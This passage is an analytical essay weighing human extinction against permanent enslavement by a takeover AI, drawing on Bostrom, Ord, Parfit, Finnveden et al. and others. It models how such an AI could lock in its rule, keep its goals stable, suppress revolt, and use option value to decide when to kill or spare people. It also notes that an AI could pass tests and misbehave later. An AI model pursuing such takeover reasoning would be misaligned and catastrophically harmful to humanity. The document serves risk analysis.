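In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez estimated how many people would have to die before the survivors were likely to die out too. She assumed the world's food, water and power systems had failed. Even if 99.99% of people died, leaving about 800,000, she thinks extinction within a generation would be fairly unlikely. Survivors could live on leftover food while they learned to farm, and one to two billion people today are already subsistence farmers.

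Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not at some point as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000. Michael Vermeer of RAND was more hopeful and thought a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population. But a group that small could starve after a bad harvest if its members had only just learned to farm. A lack of genetic variety isn't the main obstacle. Rodriguez notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

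She also worked out what would happen if 8 million people survived in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If there are *n* groups and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99ⁿ.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group of 100,000 would have a 99% chance of dying out, so she thinks even the 45% is too high. But the calculation depends on the groups' fates being independent. A drought in Peru wouldn't kill farmers in Kenya, but an AI that was heating the planet or hunting survivors would threaten every group at once. Her results therefore apply much better to a war or a plague, which eventually ends, than to a takeover in which the AI stays in power. Survivors might rebuild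 if the AI's machines broke down after the attack. If they kept working, people could have children, but they could restore their civilisation only if the AI let them.

Survivors could also fail to rebuild industry. Rodriguez thinks the most likely cause would be extreme climate change, which could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Others worry that people have already used up the coal and oil that are easiest to reach. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on the subject, commented under *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* that he thinks both an unrecoverable collapse and extinction after a collapse are unlikely.

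If everyone died, another intelligent species might evolve before the Sun made Earth too hot. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, especially if the great apes had died too, and the new species might not value anything that people do. It also couldn't evolve if an AI had covered the planet with factories.

### People restored from stored brain scans

Nobody comes back from extinction, with one proposed exception. Nate Soares suggested that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them and sell the scans to aliens. Friendly aliens might then recreate those people and give them a small part of their own territory to live in.

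Soares expects that most people would still call this death. He asks what we should say if the aliens bought several copies of the same person, first ran her mind billions of years after her body died, or altered her mind before restoring her. Ryan Greenblatt is also willing to call it death to copy people into a computer without their consent. But in one set of estimates, he didn't count people as killed if the AI froze everyone's brains and later revived them.

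He doesn't expect forced copying to be common. He thinks that once an AI had secured its power, keeping people alive in their bodies would take at most about a thousand times as many resources as keeping them as copies, and both amounts would be tiny.

Someone who believes that a perfect copy of her would be her might not call it death if an AI killed her but kept a scan of her. To bring her back, the scan would have to capture everything that mattered about her, and somebody would have to want her back. Nobody can make such a scan today. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and recreating a working mind would take much more than a wiring map.

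An AI could more easily store human DNA or frozen embryos. If someone later grew new people from these, the species would exist again, but everyone who had died would still be dead. Restoring the species therefore wouldn't undo the loss for anyone who cares mainly about the people alive now.

### How people have got free

Slavery and tyranny have ended in several ways, and most of them would be much harder to use against a superintelligence.

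| How it ended | Example | Would it work against an AI with its own robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804 | Probably not, because the AI could overpower them |
| Outside force | Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979 | Only if a rival AI or an alien civilisation intervened |
| The ruler's death | Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco died in 1975 | No, because the AI doesn't age and can keep spare copies |
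| Enforcers changing sides | Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989 | Only if the goals of the AI's copies changed |
| Economic change | Brazilian coffee planters were already hiring European immigrants when Brazil abolished slavery in 1888 | It might end the slavery, but the AI could then let people starve |

In Saint-Domingue, enslaved people outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one, and yellow fever killed much of the army that Napoleon sent to retake the colony. An AI could overcome both advantages by building as many armed drones as it needed, since disease doesn't affect drones.

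The other cases look no more promising. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine why past governments failed to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. If one AI ruled the whole world, people would have no foreign army to rescue them and no better country to compare with their own.

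Dictators seem to lose power mostly for reasons other than ageing. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that if people didn't age, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. So not ageing would probably protect an AI ruler less than not needing human soldiers and police, who can change sides. Still, Caplan thinks that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

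People would have a much better chance of escaping enslavement in the early years, while a strike could still do real damage and they remembered how to run a government. Enslavement might therefore be reversible at first and become permanent as the AI built more robots.

### Permanent enslavement as an existential risk

Researchers who study the gravest risks usually classify them by whether humanity could recover, so they put some futures with billions of survivors in the same category as extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

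Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover or cope. A stolen car affects one person, who can cope with the loss. A fatal car crash also affects one person, but Bostrom calls it terminal, meaning that it kills people or permanently ruins their chance of living the kind of life they want. His examples of terminal risks for a whole people are genocide and permanent enslavement. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humanity as a whole.

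By contrast, Bostrom thinks humanity could eventually recover from a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, however horrible it was. Enslavement by an AI would therefore count as an existential catastrophe only if it never ended, or if it did permanent damage before ending.

In his later paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, including descendants who are no longer biologically human. Read literally, this definition would also include the AI. If the AI killed everyone and settled the galaxy, that might not count as "human extinction" in his classification. It would fit better under what he calls flawed realisation, in which intelligent life reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. A galaxy where an AI kept people as slaves for ever would fit in the same class.

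In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) names three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. He divides dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that some people force on others, and those that most people want. If an AI persuaded people that serving it was the best possible life, they might be living in a dystopia they wanted. They would be less likely to escape than people held by force, because hardly anyone would try.

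In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that defining such a catastrophe as extinction alone would be too narrow, because people who study these risks are at least as concerned about other outcomes that would be similarly bad. A definition can't establish how likely enslavement is to be permanent, which depends on whether an AI could hold power and keep the same goals for a very long time.

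### How long an AI's rule could last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) would make it possible to lock in almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say a feature of the future is locked in once something removes most of the real uncertainty about how it would turn out. Examples include extinction and a world government that nobody could ever remove.

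To last, an institution would have to remember its goals accurately. Human institutions depend on written rules, which people interpret differently, but an AI could store a whole mind and ask it what to do in a new situation. It could also keep several copies of that mind to protect it from errors. Suppose it keeps three, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring a particular error in a year. If the AI compares them every year and trusts the majority, the error survives only if at least two copies acquire it in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that the error survives falls to about one in 100,000 trillion.

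The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the AI would have to spread its copies around the world. It could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption because it could use nuclear power and wouldn't need crops. It could outlast Earth by moving to other solar systems.

It would also need to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that was already far richer and better armed than everyone else could do this with loyal AIs that greatly outnumbered its opponents. It might only have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space.

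Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the AI's goals would stay the same. Error correction can preserve a file perfectly, but an AI that does anything useful has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and beliefs, and an AI's might be too. They suggest that the institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier, tested version, or have a fresh copy check the decisions of an experienced one. It could also put important questions to many copies with different experiences and follow the majority. In the extreme case, it could forbid its AIs any reasoning that might change their goals, even if this meant an end to philosophy and new technology.

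Some of these precautions might fail. An AI could pass every test and then misbehave only when it saw something its testers couldn't produce. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure whether a single hack could do worldwide damage if one institution controlled everything. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, as long as it didn't meet aliens.

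Their paper is about what would be possible, and they say little about how likely it is. They also set aside the case of a misaligned AI that has already taken over. Their arguments about storage, natural disasters and military power would also apply to that case. The problem of changing goals might be worse, because an AI that had escaped its developers' control would know how hard it is to decide what another mind will want. It could use exact copies of itself for most jobs, but would risk losing control if it built a more capable successor.

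Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In his post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he says this kind of stability, or lock-in, is one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Researchers could test on a small scale whether an AI's goals stay stable. They could give an AI agent a goal, let it work and learn for a year, and check whether it still made the same choices as a fresh copy. If its goals changed a lot even with regular resets, permanent rule by an AI would look harder to achieve.

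But a change in the AI's goals wouldn't necessarily help the people it ruled. An AI that had kept them because it wanted their admiration might stop wanting it and then have no reason to feed them. People could be unable to end their enslavement, even though the AI could end it at any time by freeing or killing them.

### How quickly people could lose the chance to respond

People would have the best chance of stopping a permanent tyranny before it was established, but they might not have long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. People would still think and hold meetings at the usual speed. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have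 had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

The paper warns that governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, and that a small group of people could use AI to take power themselves. Such a group might try to make its rule permanent in the ways Finnveden and colleagues describe. The paper recommends making this harder in advance, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries.

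According to the paper, progress would be slower in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development. If building robots and chip factories were also slow, people might have decades to reverse a bad decision. But an AI might need only a few months to take over the computers and communications that people would use to organise a response.

### What an AI couldn't undo

An AI that killed everyone and later found a use for people couldn't bring them back, except perhaps from stored records. An AI that was unsure whether people would ever be useful would therefore have a reason to keep them alive for a while, since it could still kill them later.

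In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam, and will know in ten years whether a rare plant that grows only there can cure a disease. Flooding the valley would wipe out the plant permanently, but the government can still build the dam later if it waits. If it only compares the dam's average benefits with the valley's, it will undervalue the chance to decide after learning about the plant. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open, which exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

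To apply this to an AI, let *G* be what it gains by killing everyone, *q* the chance that people turn out to be useful, and *B* what they would then be worth to it. Let *K* be what it loses by keeping them until it finds out. If *B* is larger than *G*, it does better to wait if

*q*(*B* − *G*) > *K*

Suppose killing people yields the AI 10 units (*G*), keeping them has a 5% chance (*q*) of yielding 100 (*B*), and waiting loses it 1 (*K*). If the AI had to choose now between killing people and keeping them for ever, it would kill them, because keeping them has an expected yield of only 5 units. If it can wait, it has a 5% chance of getting 100 units and a 95% chance of killing them later and getting 10. Its expected gain from waiting is 5 + 9.5 − 1 = 13.5 units, which is more than the 10 it would get by killing them now, so it waits.

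The loss from waiting could be very small, as with the delay needed to spare people. *The precipice* puts it at about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies a year, so an AI that spent a century studying people would lose about one part in 50 million. Even an AI that was indifferent to people might accept this if it thought they could help it understand how intelligent life develops, or that aliens might one day trade something for them.

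This works only if people are harmless in the meantime, since a successful revolt could also be irreversible for the AI. But even an AI with nothing to fear wouldn't have to keep everyone. It could keep 10,000 people, along with DNA, brain scans and recordings of everyone else, and use the rest of the planet immediately. If it later found that people were useful, it could breed more. At 2% growth a year, 10,000 people would become 8 billion in about 690 years, which is a short time for an AI that plans to last for billions of years.

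Suppose the small group and the records preserved 90% of the value people might have to the AI, and keeping them took almost no resources. The AI would then expect 14 units (0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 10), slightly more than the 13.5 it would expect from keeping everybody. With these numbers, it would do better to kill nearly everyone as long as the small group and the records preserved more than 80% of that value.

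They might preserve much less if the value depended on people living in large, free societies, or if the aliens would pay only for people whom the AI hadn't harmed. A superintelligence with good records might also become sure within a few years that it had no use for people, and option value would then give it no reason to keep even the 10,000.

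## Whether enslavement would be worse than extinction

A permanent harm isn't always worse than a temporary one. Most people would rather have a lifelong scar than a shattered leg that heals in a year. So the fact that extinction can't be undone doesn't by itself make it the worst thing an AI could do to humanity, though people often conclude that it does.

If an AI could make either extinction or enslavement permanent, irreversibility alone would give no reason to fear one more than the other. The comparison would depend on whether an Earth without people is worse than one where generation after generation is forced to work.

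### What humanity would lose

The best-known argument that extinction is uniquely bad comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because the deaths of the last 1% would also prevent the rest of humanity's possible history. If that whole history took up one day, everything so far would have happened in less than a second.

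Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others think the sum of happiness matters little, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret the lost achievements, since the greatest ones probably lie ahead.

Most people don't seem to share his view. The Psychologist describes a study in which 1,251 members of the British public considered variations on the comparison. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second, even though in this version the worst outcome kills an additional fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth.

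Parfit was comparing numbers of deaths, but his reasons also apply to enslavement. An AI that ruled people for ever would end their progress towards a just world, and perhaps their art and science too. Anyone who cares most about such achievements should therefore think permanent enslavement nearly as bad as extinction.

For a utilitarian, the answer depends first on whether the enslaved people were happy or miserable on balance. If they were slightly happy, humanity would have lost most of its future happiness but not all of it. If they were miserable, their enslavement would be worse than extinction, and every further century would add to the misery. The long future that makes extinction so bad in Parfit's argument would therefore make enslavement even worse. The careers charity 80,000 Hours likewise says in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad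 as extinction or possibly worse.

### Dying out and being gone

If a superintelligence killed everyone over the course of a week, nearly all philosophers would agree that the week was terrible, but they disagree about whether anything bad would remain once everyone was dead.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, sees nothing wrong with humanity dying out because people freely decide not to have children. If an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to make that choice, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later, people with this view would not object. They would still regard an AI killing everyone in a week as the worst of all catastrophes, because no other could kill so many. The killing might also cause a kind of despair that ordinary disasters don't, since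 nobody could take comfort in the thought that others would live on.

On a further-loss view, extinction is bad because no people would exist afterwards, as well as because of the deaths. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though it would hurt nobody alive. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years. If each of those lives mattered as much as a life today, the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive now would be about 1/60,000 of the loss.

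Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one with them, either because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. Nearly all oppose killing anyone. David Benatar, the best known, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. Most would therefore condemn the AI's attack but think the world was better afterward.

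These views were developed to judge extinction, but they also suggest different judgements about enslavement.

| View | If an AI kills everyone in a week | If an AI enslaves people for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Could be worse, because the suffering never stops |
| Further-loss | Worse than the deaths alone, because humanity also loses its future | Depends on how much of value survives |
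| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is terrible, but the empty world is an improvement | Probably worse, because the suffering continues |

Even if an AI enslaved relatively few people at a time, the total would grow large over time. If it kept 10 million people at work for a million years, and each lived for 50 years, 200 billion people would live and die in slavery, about 24 times as many as are alive today. Someone who counts only suffering and early deaths could reasonably think this much worse than an extinction that took a week.

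### A kind master

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers taking control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that being a pet would be a disaster even if the owner were kind.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes, without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. This is true even if it never interferes. A slave whose owner has never given him an order is still unfree, because the owner could give one at any time.

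Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the end, remove it, and people couldn't remove a superintelligence. Even if it never wanted to harm them, their safety would depend on what it happened to want. To be free, they would need an AI that was incapable of turning against them, and he doubts that anyone could limit it in this way.

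Pettit also proposes a test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence because they would try to please it in case it changed its mind about them, much as cats and dogs work to please their owners.

Sparrow argues well that comfort under an AI wouldn't make up for the loss of control, but he doesn't show that the loss would be worse than death. He calls people slaves if they are at an AI's mercy, even if it never makes them work, so most of what he describes is disempowerment. He doesn't say whether this would be better or worse than extinction, and he allows that in some circumstances people might be wise to accept life as an AI's pets. An AI that killed everyone would also have had unchecked power over them, and used it in one of the worst possible ways. Someone who preferred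 extinction would have to believe that life without freedom isn't worth living.

### Red or dead

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it would be better to be "red", meaning ruled by the Soviet Union, or dead in a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) gives two reasons for thinking that war would be worse for those it killed. First, most people in the West would probably find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did. Second, those who would rather die than submit could still choose to die, whereas a war would kill people who wanted to live, so anyone who values liberty should prefer Soviet rule because it leaves that choice to each person.

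Both reasons are weaker when the ruler is an AI. People could observe life under Soviet rule, but nobody knows what life under an AI would be like. An AI that needed its workers might also prevent them from choosing death, just as slave traders hung nets along the sides of their ships to stop captives from jumping overboard.

McMahan's two reasons also concern people who are already alive. After a century, almost everyone under the AI would have been born into servitude, and a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting. A woman in constant pain may want to live for her children's sake but wouldn't choose that life for a child. So even if every enslaved person wanted to go on living, that wouldn't prove it was good for the AI to keep breeding more of them.

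The enslaved people might say they were happy. This would normally be strong evidence that they were, but an AI that controlled everything they read and heard could have taught them to say it.

Another reply is that living people can hope for something better. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell writes that the American philosopher Sidney Hook thought it would be better for humanity to cease to exist than for Russia to rule the world. According to a passage in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he was horrified to hear Eleanor Roosevelt express a similar preference during a BBC discussion. Russell answered Hook that nobody knows the future, and that it might be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. He pointed out that only a generation separated the terrible rule of Genghis Khan from the admirable rule of Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty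 of examples on the other side, and that his own appeal to hope wasn't a logical argument.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 fits Russell's view quite well. Unlike the khans, though, an AI might never have a successor.

Whether a chance of freedom makes enslavement better than extinction depends on how bad permanent enslavement would be. Suppose a free future has a value of 100, extinction 0, and permanent enslavement −5. If enslaved people have a 10% chance of getting free fairly soon, survival has an average value of 5.5 (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5), so it is better than extinction. If permanent enslavement has a value of −900, survival is better only if the chance of freedom is above 90%.

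### Suffering on a vast scale

Some researchers worry most about futures with far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. They call these suffering risks, or s-risks, and the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017) describes them as the worst existential risks. The victims could be humans, animals or digital minds, although philosophers dispute whether software could suffer.

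According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the worst of these outcomes seem much less likely than human extinction. Very few possible goals include making anyone suffer, so if developers fail completely to give an AI the goals they intend, it will probably be indifferent to people. An indifferent AI may have a reason to kill people who are in its way, but not to keep them alive in pain. There is also no direct evidence of suffering on such a scale.

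An AI could still cause suffering through carelessness. DiGiovanni compares this with slavery, in which owners mostly wanted labour and gave too little thought to what their victims went through. An AI might make vast numbers of digital minds do its computing, or simulate the evolution of whole worlds of animals to predict what alien civilisations would be like. If those minds could suffer, an indifferent AI wouldn't do any extra work needed to design ones that couldn't.

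Deliberate cruelty is more likely to come from a person who controls an AI than from the AI itself. Psychologists have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a willingness to manipulate others tend to occur together, so people who enjoy hurting others may also be unusually good at gaining power. A dictator could also punish his enemies without limit because he believes, as many people do, that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. An AI might learn to be vengeful too, from human writing or from training that rewarded retaliation.

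An AI might also try to cause suffering because its developers had almost succeeded in making it kind. In 2019, OpenAI was training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce as much of that text as possible. A similar mistake could make an AI trained to reduce suffering try to increase it, which DiGiovanni calls a near miss. Partial success could therefore be more dangerous than complete failure, because an AI that had never learned to pay attention to suffering couldn't go wrong in this way.

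Finally, AIs might hurt people as a tactic. Suppose one AI cares about people and its rival doesn't. The rival could threaten to torture people unless it gets more territory, and might carry out the threat if the first AI refuses. Both AIs would do better to reach a deal, but they might fail to, just as human governments sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

An AI that killed everyone could still cause suffering on this scale, for example by filling other planets with suffering digital minds. Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering therefore can't assume that human extinction would be better than enslavement.

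### When the less likely outcome matters more

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that an AI permanently enslaves people. As before, a free future is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0. Let *v* be the value of permanent enslavement.

Extinction would lose 100 units, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Enslavement would lose 100 − *v*, so its expected loss is

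0.01 × (100 − *v*)

| Life under the AI | Value of that future (*v*) | Expected loss from enslavement | Expected loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, but forced to work | 50 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Neither good nor bad on balance | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| As bad as a free future is good | −100 | 2 | 20 |
| Extremely bad | −1,900 | 20 | 20 |
| Worse still, or with far more victims | −10,000 | 101 | 20 |

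In this example, enslavement matters more than extinction only if *v* is below −1,900, meaning enslavement would have to be more than 19 times as bad as a free future is good. Many people will doubt that any future could be that bad. But some philosophers believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the most intense suffering, and they could put *v* lower than any number in the table.

Someone with an equivalence view doesn't count the loss of future people, so she would compare different numbers. With the same probabilities, extinction would cause an expected 1.66 billion early deaths (20% of 8.3 billion). Enslaving 10 million people at a time for a million years would cause an expected 2 billion lives in slavery (1% of 200 billion). Enslavement therefore matters slightly more if she thinks a life in slavery is as bad as an early death, but extinction matters more if she thinks it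 is half as bad.

This method lets even a very unlikely outcome dominate the calculation if someone imagines it to be terrible enough. If the chance of enslavement were only 0.1%, it would still matter more than extinction if its value were below −19,900. Both the probability and the value would be guesses, so a result that depends on a tiny chance of an extremely bad outcome deserves little confidence.

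The numbers can still help in choosing between policies. McMahan compared policies by how much each would raise or lower the chances of nuclear war and Soviet domination. Suppose that training an AI to care about people would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 15%, but near misses would raise the chance of permanent enslavement from 1% to 1.1%. The training would reduce the expected loss from extinction by 5 units. If *v* is −100, it would increase the expected loss from enslavement by only 0.2 units, so it would be well worth doing. It would do more harm than good only if *v* were below −4,900.
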